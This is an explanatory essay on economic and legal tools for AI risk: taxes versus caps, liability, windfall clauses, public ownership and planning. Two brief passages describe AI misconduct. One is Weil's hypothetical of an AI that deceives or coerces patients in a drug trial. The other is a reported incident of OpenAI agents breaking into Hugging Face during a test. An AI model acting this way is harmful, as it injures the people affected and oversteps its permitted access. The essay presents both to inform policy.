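It is hard to prove that a developer has made its systems less dangerous. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a company may pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much. An inspector can check whether a developer keeps its model on secure servers, but it is harder to check whether the model will still refuse to help a skilled and patient attacker a year from now. A rebate would therefore encourage companies to spend on safeguards that are easy to verify,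 which may not be the ones that matter most. It would also work much like a law that requires those safeguards, except that a company could choose to pay the higher tax instead.

### A tax or a cap

A government could limit the amount of dangerous activity instead of taxing it. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know how much companies gain from the activity.

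Suppose AI companies are expected to earn $20 billion from the year's first large training run and $1 billion less from each run after that. The expected harm to others is $3 billion for the first run and rises by $3 billion with each further run. The fifth run is worth doing because it earns $16 billion and does $15 billion of harm, but the sixth would earn $15 billion and do $18 billion of harm, so it isn't worth doing. The regulator can get the companies to do exactly five runs either by capping the number at five or by taxing each run at $15.5 billion.

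If every run turns out to earn $8 billion more than the regulator thought, the best number of runs is seven. The cap holds the companies to five, so society loses the $6 billion net benefit of the other two. Under the tax, the companies do thirteen runs, and the last six do $78 billion more harm than good.

The tax does so badly because the harm rises steeply. If every run did the same $15.5 billion of harm, the right number would be thirteen runs, and the tax would lead to that number. The cap would then prevent eight worthwhile runs, at a cost of $32 billion.

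Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is σ²(c − b)/(2c²). Here b is how fast the harm from one more run rises, c is how fast the gain from one more run falls, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the gains. The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the cap when b is larger. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects a tax and a cap equally, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about gains. So not knowing the probability of a catastrophe is not in itself a reason to prefer a cap.

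A cap might work better than a tax if the danger has a threshold. If models below some level of ability can't help anyone make a pandemic virus and models above it can, the harm rises very steeply at that level, so a cap just below it is much safer than a tax. But this depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere over a wide range, each step up in ability adds the same amount of expected harm, as in the example where the tax did better. The case for a cap is therefore strongest when tests show that a particular danger is close.

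The effect of a tax on AI developers is also unusually hard to predict. Investors who already accept OpenAI's losses may cover almost any tax, or may suddenly stop funding the company altogether. A cap avoids this guesswork, but a public body then has to decide who may use the permitted amount.

### Paying after the event

Governments could also leave the estimate to the developer by making it pay for whatever harm it causes. The developer would then have a reason to work out its own risks, and it probably knows more about them than the treasury does. A careful developer pays less because it causes fewer accidents.

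This fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed the problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A judgment-proof defendant, one that cannot pay what a court orders, takes too little care. Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion disaster, reducing the expected harm by $5 billion. A company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion, so the safeguard reduces its shareholders' expected loss by only $100 million, and they gain nothing by spending more than that on it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or ten million.

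Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the danger they create when a smaller accident reveals it. In his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they fall ill. The patients would receive ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a system with this fault might have caused.

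Each patient's punitive award would be S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A). N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. C_P is the patient's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total ordinary damages the system could be expected to cause. If N is $1 billion and the patient has $5 million of an expected $50 million in damages, the first two terms give $100 million. The last fraction compares how much preventing this sort of injury would help prevent the catastrophe (E_P) with how much preventing the average injury would (E_A). If it would help half as much, the award is $50 million.

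Juries would still have to estimate N, which depends on the same unknown probability as the tax. Weil suggests that experts test how likely a system is to be capable of each kind of disaster, and then how likely it is to cause one if it can. They would at least be examining a particular system with a known fault. He also suggests that courts base C_T on the harm the system has done, but this would charge too little. Suppose equally dangerous systems each create $1 billion of expected harm, and only one in ten ever has a revealing accident. If developers paid $1 billion after each such accident, they would pay only $100 million per system on average. The award would need to be $10 billion, which a smaller company couldn't pay.

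Compulsory insurance is meant to help cover harm that a developer couldn't pay for itself. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes requiring it for training and deploying advanced systems, and a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes a requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will inspect developers and charge careless ones more, which a flat tax doesn't do. If a developer with $1 billion could cause $20 billion of harm, insurance could cover the difference, but it couldn't cover $100 trillion because insurers can go bankrupt too.

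Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the proposal would not work for disasters that come without smaller accidents first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He responds by giving heavy weight to the link between small and large accidents, but that link is one of the hardest parts of the formula to estimate. Liability is also weak against a foreign developer with no local assets to seize, and against governments, which are often immune from lawsuits.

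In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil nevertheless argues that AI policy should rely mainly on liability. He disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Their view seems better supported for catastrophes, because courts handle the largest harms worst.

### Taxing the AI itself

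*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes taxing the AI system instead of the company that owns it. The law would treat a system such as ChatGPT as a legal person, as it does a corporation, and tax its income at a rate that depends on a harm score. If a system earned $1 billion and its score put it in a 10 percent bracket, it would owe $100 million. If it began to produce more false accusations against real people, its rate might rise to 30 percent and its tax to $300 million. The owner would score the system first, and the tax authority would audit the score. As with Irwin and colleagues' token tax, the revenue would go to the countries where the users are.

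The proposal separates the AI system from its owner because Google and Microsoft earn most of their money in other ways, and a higher tax on the whole company would be a poor response to one harmful product. Avi-Yonah told Michigan Law that he worries most about who would set the scores. He would prefer an outside agency to the tax authority.

The proposed tax suits harms that happen often enough to measure. An auditor can ask a chatbot 10,000 questions and count the false answers, but cannot count catastrophes that haven't happened. A tax on income would also miss a dangerous model that its developer gives away. Avi-Yonah and colleagues limit their proposal to existing AI. They exclude systems that match or exceed general human intelligence, which they regard as theoretical, although much of the concern about loss of control is about those systems.

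The proposal could make catastrophic risk worse through the rule it uses to get each AI system into a separate company. Owners would be fully liable for a system's actions unless they put it in a company with no other assets, which the article compares to what businesses did with asbestos. An owner worth $2 trillion could then limit its liability to whatever that small company holds, which is a more severe form of the problem Shavell described.

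### How much danger to accept

A corrective tax is meant to make developers choose as a government would if it counted everyone's gains and losses. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models that choice. In the model, each year of using AI makes people richer and adds to the chance of extinction. A planner chooses how many years to continue to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from consumption, according to notes from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023).

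The planner should stop when u/(u′c) = g/δ. The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose it is worth six times at the start. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (which then depends on the logarithm of c), the planner continues for 40 years. Survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. If each doubling adds less than the one before (for example, if well-being depends on −1/c), the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

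So people who agree on the danger could still disagree about whether to accept it. Jones also finds that larger risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes, because people would then be weighing the lives AI might take against the lives it might save.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024) models a society that learns about a new technology's danger over time. Each sector of the economy can adopt the technology, which grows faster than the old one but might prove disastrous, and some sectors may be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Suppose a technology brings in $10 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion of permanent damage, and a year of research would show whether it will. Waiting for the research costs $10 billion and avoids $20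 billion of expected harm. There would be much less reason to wait if people could undo the damage by switching the technology off.

They also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains. A single policy for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, which is another argument against a flat tax. The case for delay is weaker if people can discover the danger only by using the technology widely, since waiting would then teach them little.

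### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much society should spend to make AI safer, assuming that companies will develop it anyway. He assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a person's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, it should spend 8.3 percent.

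If the risk were only 0.1 percent and everything else stayed the same, Jones's equations imply that society should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP but was zero in about a third of the simulations. The least certain assumption may be how much spending reduces the risk, for which there is hardly any evidence.

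Jones thinks spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or $310 billion a year, would be justified in most cases. That is almost three times the current annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so taxes on those two companies could not raise nearly enough. He suggests a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

Much smaller sums would still greatly expand what the government can do. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A 10 percent tax on the two companies' revenue could raise about a thousand times that amount, and no one would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to set it. But the money would reach the center only if Congress reserved it for that use.

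## Public ownership of AI companies

Shares can give their holders a claim on a company's income with little control over the company, as Anthropic's nearly voteless Class N shares do. By contrast, the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the US government obtained in 2025 lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, but it pays no dividends.

Plans to give the public a stake in AI often promise both a share of the profits and a say in companies' decisions. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as only one of several meanings of "democratising AI", and a company can share its profits without giving the public any say in its decisions.

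### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a claim on income alone. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from an Oxford research centre, proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. It measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A shorter paper of the same name (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests rates that rise in brackets, like those of an income tax. Its example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion.

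| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Company gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than 10 percent of the profit. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so today a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit and 1 percent on the next $1.08 trillion. A company that earned $1.2 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would give away $10.8 billion. The clause would therefore raise little money unless AI made a company more profitable than any in history.

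Because a windfall is so unlikely, the promise costs little to make. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that if a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in their example, the expected cost would be about $650 million in present value, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They therefore think directors could sign without breaching their duty to shareholders. But a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing, and with Anthropic worth around $2 trillion, it may already be late to ask companies to sign.

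The distributor, the body that receives and spends the money, would be responsible for enforcement. It signs the contract with the company and could sue if the company broke it. Members of the public would have to rely on the distributor to sue.

A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can count the profits of the whole group. It might also sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would itself count as profit. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post about English law, describes a case this answer doesn't cover, in which a developer sells a promising model for a lump sum years before any windfall. A court would not undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith, and it might treat the lost windfall as too speculative to compensate. The developer could then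 profit from breaking the contract. The post suggests promising a special class of shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that the other side can't buy elsewhere.

A company facing such a large payment would also have reason to spend heavily on lawyers. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the clause, according to *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Under the brackets above, such a company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it would have no reason to spend more than that, but nobody will spend a comparable sum on drafting the contract. A reader of the post replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since a judge's decision depends mostly on the evidence once both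 sides have good lawyers. That is probably true in court, but it is less reassuring about bribes and threats, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among the ways so powerful a company could avoid paying.

The clause gives outsiders no say in what the company builds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could pay in shares, but they want those shares to be non-voting. The clause might still affect safety indirectly. If the winner of a race to build advanced AI has to give away part of its profit, each competitor has slightly less reason to neglect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the clause as a response to the dangers of such a race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues the opposite, saying that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers and concentrate power in their hands. A company that keeps 90 percent of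 a $5 trillion profit still gains so much that the clause probably won't slow anyone down much.

Its clearest advantage over a national tax is that the distributor could spend the money anywhere in the world.

### Offers of a stake

A public wealth fund is a state-run investment fund whose income goes to citizens or public spending. OpenAI proposed one for the US in a policy document on 6 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI's web page for the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

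In July, it became public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company and had suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Five percent of Anthropic is worth about $100 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give every American about $15 annually. The stake would carry at most 5 percent of the votes, too few to outvote the other shareholders when they agree.

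According to the findings in a Senate bill, Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund (another name for a public wealth fund) both to share wealth and to "shape the sector's behavior". That would give the public a claim to control as well as income. But the bill's sponsor wants to show that the industry supports him, and he also counts Elon Musk as a supporter because Musk proposed government cheques, which don't require public ownership. Anthropic's words are not evidence that it would give up any particular share of its stock.

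Donald Trump has been more interested in chipmakers. In August 2025, days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign, he said the executive had agreed to his request for 10 percent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was grants that Intel had won but not yet received, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). It got 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat or other rights over how the company is run, according to the Slovak magazine Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia*. By April 2026 the shares were worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

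At the time of the Intel deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in Nvidia because the company didn't need financial support (Quartz, *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). Trump returned to the idea on 23 November 2026, when he told CNBC that he would have loved a stake but didn't want to get sued. He later told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", and on 1 December the news site Semafor reported that he had raised the idea in private.

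Price is the main obstacle. Ten percent of Nvidia would cost about $375 billion, more than 40 times what the government paid for its Intel shares, according to the finanzen.at investor column *Did President Trump Just Give Another Reason to Buy Nvidia Stock?* (2026). Nvidia also has no grants comparable to Intel's that the government could convert into shares. The government would have to find the money, pass a tax payable in shares, or offer Nvidia something else, such as permission to sell more chips to China.

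### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own half of every large AI company. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes. Like Casar's and Kelly's bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't pass, though Sanders could introduce it again.

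The tax applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses have gross receipts of more than $200 million a year, so OpenAI would owe it despite its losses. AI businesses include developing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 calculations to train, running AI data centres, making chips and other hardware for them, and making robots that use AI. Nvidia would also owe the tax, as would many companies that have never trained a model.

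The threshold is abrupt. A company worth $5 billion with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, but if it sold another $2 million of services, it would owe shares worth $2.5 billion.

*An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the centre-right American Action Forum, points out that companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. The bill sets the tax at whatever amount leaves the Treasury with 50 percent of all shares after the company has paid. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones to the government. Issuing 50 would give the government only 50 of 150 shares, or a third. The original shareholders would keep their 100 shares but own half of the company instead of all of it.

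The public would also keep its half when the company issued more shares, including to employees, because the company would have to give the Treasury an equal number free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax and has 200 million shares at $500 each. It sells 50 million new shares to investors and gives another 50 million to the Treasury. The investors will pay only $400 a share, because the free shares dilute theirs, so the company raises $20 billion, bringing its value to $120 billion. The Treasury's half rises from $50 billion to $60 billion, while the original owners' shares fall from $50 billion to $40 billion. In effect, the original owners give the Treasury $1 for every $2 the company raises.

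That would seriously deter new investment. The state would bear none of the cost, whereas it would share the cost under Korinek and Lockwood's cash-flow tax. The first tax does less damage because it falls on investments that people have already made, although they may fear that another industry will be next. Companies could borrow instead of issuing shares, but lenders may not want to finance losses as large as OpenAI's.

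The bill would also split up companies such as Google and Microsoft. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, would have 90 days to separate each AI company from all other businesses. The AI company could not own shares in another kind of business, lend to it, or share directors with it. Google would have to separate its models and data centres from its search engine, which relies on them. For comparison, the telephone company AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The bill would also bar companies in other businesses from holding an AI company, which could force Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic.

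### What the fund would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its estimate of the fund's size on valuations in June 2026. Each year the fund could pay out 5 percent of its average market value, minus its running costs. The US has about 342 million people.

| Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|
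| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| $5.6 trillion | $281 billion | $822 |
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |

The middle row shows how a fall in one company's value could affect the payments. Nvidia lost $2.75 trillion in market value in 45 days in the autumn of 2026, according to another investor column, finanzen.at's *President Donald Trump Just Floated the Idea of the U.S. Government Buying* (2026). Half of a loss that size, if it lasted, would reduce a $7 trillion fund to about $5.6 trillion. In the last row, the value of all the companies has halved.

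Sanders' office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But the public would still bear half of the companies' losses, and people who had come to count on $1,023 would receive $512 instead.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Fortune (2026) attributes the payments to an expected 5 percent dividend from the AI companies. The fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than six times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia could contribute, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reported operating losses in the third quarter. The commission that manages the fund could sell shares, but that would reduce the public's stake below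 half, and the bill prohibits payouts that require a sale.

Congress would also have to approve the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

### Whether ownership brings control

| Scheme | Claim on income | Claim on control |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Up to half of profits above 10% of world output, and nothing on profits below 0.1% | None |
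| Reported OpenAI offer | 5% | At most 5% of the votes |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | No board seat |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Veto over certain decisions |
| Sanders bill | 50% | 50% of the votes, and board seats |

Sanders' fund would belong to a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate members from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could be from one party. The commission would cast the fund's votes and put representatives on each company's board. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this amounts to an entirely new regulatory regime.

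The commission would have half the votes. If every other shareholder opposed it, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail. But some shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win.

Special classes of shares would not protect the founders' control, because the Treasury would receive half of each class. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share to the Treasury. If the two shares split that class's 50.1 percent of the votes equally, the Treasury would have half of all votes and the founders just over a quarter.

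But shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. They elect directors, who appoint the managers. If the commission's representatives held five of ten board seats, they could block anything that needed the board's approval, since a tied vote fails. Managers could still release a model without the board's approval unless the board had already voted to require it, and that vote would also need a majority.

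Directors' legal duties can also limit an owner's control. A director normally has to serve the company and its shareholders, and one who delayed a profitable model for the public's sake might be sued. The bill removes that obstacle for the commission's representatives, who could pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders. A private investor with half the stock would not have this protection, so much of the commission's power would come from the law rather than its shares. However, the bill doesn't rank these goals, even though they can conflict. For example, releasing a risky model early might help a company's solvency but endanger the public.

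The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, which would make the commission much less useful against catastrophic risk. An owner of half of every leading developer could, in principle, get them all to slow down together, so that none fell behind the others. The rule is presumably meant to prevent a cartel, but it would probably also forbid a joint delay of new models. The commission could still ask one company to be careful, but that company's managers could reply that a rival would overtake them. An ordinary safety law avoids this problem because it applies to all the companies at once.

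The courts might block the plan. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but this doesn't apply to taxes. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying them for it. AI companies would argue that a tax payable only in shares is the same thing. The government would answer that the raisin programme was not a tax and that Congress has very broad power to tax.

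The commission's independence may be easier to attack. Under the bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. If it struck down this one too, a president could replace commissioners who disobeyed him and would then control half the votes in every large American AI company. People who fear that a small group will use AI to seize power would have good reason to prefer the present arrangement.

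Even an independent commission might not vote to block a harmful model. Suppose a model would earn $3 billion in profit and cause $2 billion of expected harm to the public. Private shareholders would release it, because they would bear little of the harm. The public would receive $1.5 billion of the profit, which is less than the harm. Commissioners who counted both would therefore stop the release, but those who counted only the money would allow it.

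The payments would push commissioners to protect the fund's value. If a long pause in releasing new models reduced that value by 20 percent, each person's payment would fall by about $205. Everyone would know why, but they wouldn't see any disaster the pause had prevented. Five-year terms would shield the commissioners from some of this pressure, but the politicians who choose them face elections. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and American Action Forum predicts that government directors would slow innovation. Both may overestimate how much voters would want a slowdown once those voters were receiving a share of the gains.

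### The state as owner and regulator

CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, of the companies in which the federal government acquired stakes during the second Trump administration. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He also objects that Congress did not approve the purchases, whereas it had authorised the bank rescues of 2008.

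Part of the problem is that a government may favour companies it partly owns over their rivals. The US government owns a tenth of Intel but no comparable share of its rival AMD, so it gains if it steers a contract to Intel. It may also be reluctant to let Intel fail. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute, an economics research group, told Quartz that states tend to give more support to companies they have already put money into.

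Ownership can also weaken the rules for a whole industry. If lifting the restrictions on chip sales to China added $200 billion to Nvidia's value, a government with a 10 percent stake would gain $20 billion. Officials may have personal interests too. According to IBTimes UK, Trump's financial disclosure shows purchases of up to $265,000 of Nvidia stock in September 2026, although the White House says independent managers make his investments. Sanders' bill would bar commissioners from holding shares in AI companies, but not the president who nominates them.

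Defenders of the stakes have some good answers. Bessent argues that the US neglected critical industries for decades and has to be able to supply itself. Taxpayers also received shares in return for $5.7 billion in grants that Intel would otherwise have received without giving up any. And the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through the corporate income tax. At the full 21 percent rate, it receives $21 of each $100 of profit. A 10 percent stake would entitle it to at most another $7.90, a tenth of the remaining $79.

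This last answer works better for the industry as a whole than for individual companies. A stake in Intel would give the government a reason to prefer it to AMD, which a general tax does not. Sanders' bill would largely avoid favouritism among the big AI companies because the public would own half of each, but this would also give the government a far larger interest in the value of the whole industry, including any value that comes from weak safety rules. The commission would be separate from the agencies that write those rules, and it would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. Congress, however, would both make the safety laws and spend the fund's income.

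The government also has a lot of influence over these companies without owning them. The Trump administration obtained a tenth of Intel for the government when it wasn't yet a shareholder. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after he left, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint. The government had no stake in Nvidia, but it decided where the company could sell its chips, which probably gave it more leverage than a tenth of the shares would have.

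## Public planning of AI development

Under public planning, the government decides which AI training runs go ahead, whereas a tax or a rule of conduct leaves that choice to the companies. If five companies each wanted to train a very large model this year, a planner could approve three of the runs, schedule the first for March, and give a cancer institute the chips that one of the two rejected companies wanted. The US government did this kind of planning on a small scale when it decided which Nvidia chips could go to China.

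Licensing is a form of planning if officials can turn down a safe applicant because they think three training runs are enough, but it is only a rule if everyone who passes a published test gets a licence. Under a cap like the one Weitzman analysed, officials can choose who gets the permits, or the government can auction them and let the market decide.

### Galbraith and the plans companies already make

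In *Economics and the Public Purpose* (1973), the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large corporations already plan much of the economy. They commit money to new technology years before they can sell the resulting products, so they can't leave prices and demand to the market. They control their prices, persuade consumers to buy, and get the government to support them. Galbraith called the thousand or so largest corporations the "planning system". He thought the specialists who ran them, the "technostructure", wanted security and growth more than the highest possible profit, and had enough influence over the state to get public money spent on what suited them. On this view, a free market isn't a real alternative to planning, so what matters is whose purposes the planning serves. Galbraith wanted voters to first free the state from the corporations' influence and then use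 it to direct the corporations.

AI developers fit part of this description. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those deals help determine what chip factories and power companies will build for years to come. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* criticizes AI companies for reshaping markets and infrastructure while the public has no real means of holding them to account.

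The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy, reviewing Galbraith's book in The New York Review of Books, objected that big companies aren't a planning system, because they plan internally but not together. He also thought managers still pursued profit and fired specialists who didn't. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) reports a similar criticism, that Galbraith never explained how separate companies' plans add up to one plan. Reason's *Galbraith's Public Purpose* (1974) contrasts Galbraith's focus on the structure of the economy with the Austrian school's view of it as a process.

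Sweezy's first point seems right about AI, since each developer plans its own training runs and nobody decides how fast the industry as a whole should move. But this doesn't weaken the case for public planning. Galbraith's followers would find it harder to answer his other point, that a public planner would serve the rich because they control the government as well as the corporations. If AI companies have that much influence in Washington, a planning agency could end up protecting them from competitors.

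### What a planner could decide, and by what power

The narrowest form of planning is a licence for large training runs. A developer would describe the planned run, its security and its tests, and officials would approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Only Congress could create such a body, and it has not done so.

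More recent plans have focused on the stage after training. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test them. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments need to restrict development rather than deployment, and to do so worldwide. A July 2026 incident supports the focus on development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, so checking models only before release would have come too late.

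A planner could also allocate compute. From 1943 the US War Production Board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among government agencies, which passed their shares on to manufacturers. The board relied on wartime laws, and a factory without an allotment couldn't get the metal. With the same power over chips, an agency could give a developer 60,000 of the 100,000 it had ordered and send the rest to hospitals. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies contribute, but doesn't require developers to contribute.

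Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, suggests that AI may need the treatment the New Deal gave to public utilities. He draws on the historian William Novak, who describes how American reformers extended price controls and permanent supervision from railways and water companies to ice plants and milk. The Supreme Court accepted New York's power to fix the price of milk in 1934. A utility commission usually approves large new plants before a company builds them, and then sets prices to bring in

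R = O + D + rB

where O is running costs, D is the yearly wear on equipment, B is the value of what the company has built, and r is the return the commission allows. For a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of running costs, $2 billion of wear and a 9 percent return, R is $4.9 billion a year.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company tends to build too much when regulators allow it a return on capital higher than what it pays for that capital. If the allowed return is 9 percent and capital costs the company 7 percent, every extra $1 billion of data centres adds $20 million a year to its profit. A commission that set AI prices this way without also controlling construction could therefore speed up the industry it was supposed to restrain.

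In an emergency, the president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew, to allocate scarce materials, collect information from industry, and require companies to fill defence orders before any others. President Biden used the power to collect information in an October 2023 executive order, which made developers report on models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Defense Department had threatened to use the act to make the company remove limits on the military's use of Claude. Congress wrote the law mainly to increase production, so it is better suited to speeding up an AI project than to stopping one.

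The state could also build models itself. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier, 2024) proposes a "public option", in which the government decides how its own models are designed and private companies have to compete with them. This needs only a budget from Congress, but it leaves private developers free to train whatever they like.

Nationalisation would put private AI developers under government ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress established in 1946, took control of the laboratories, factories and staff that had produced the atomic bomb. OODA Loop describes a proposal to copy the commission's model for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private companies operating it, and rejects the idea as a threat to innovation. The government had paid for the bomb project from the start, but it would have to buy Anthropic, which at around $2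 trillion would cost more than a third of annual federal revenue. A president couldn't bypass Congress by citing an emergency. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no power to do so.

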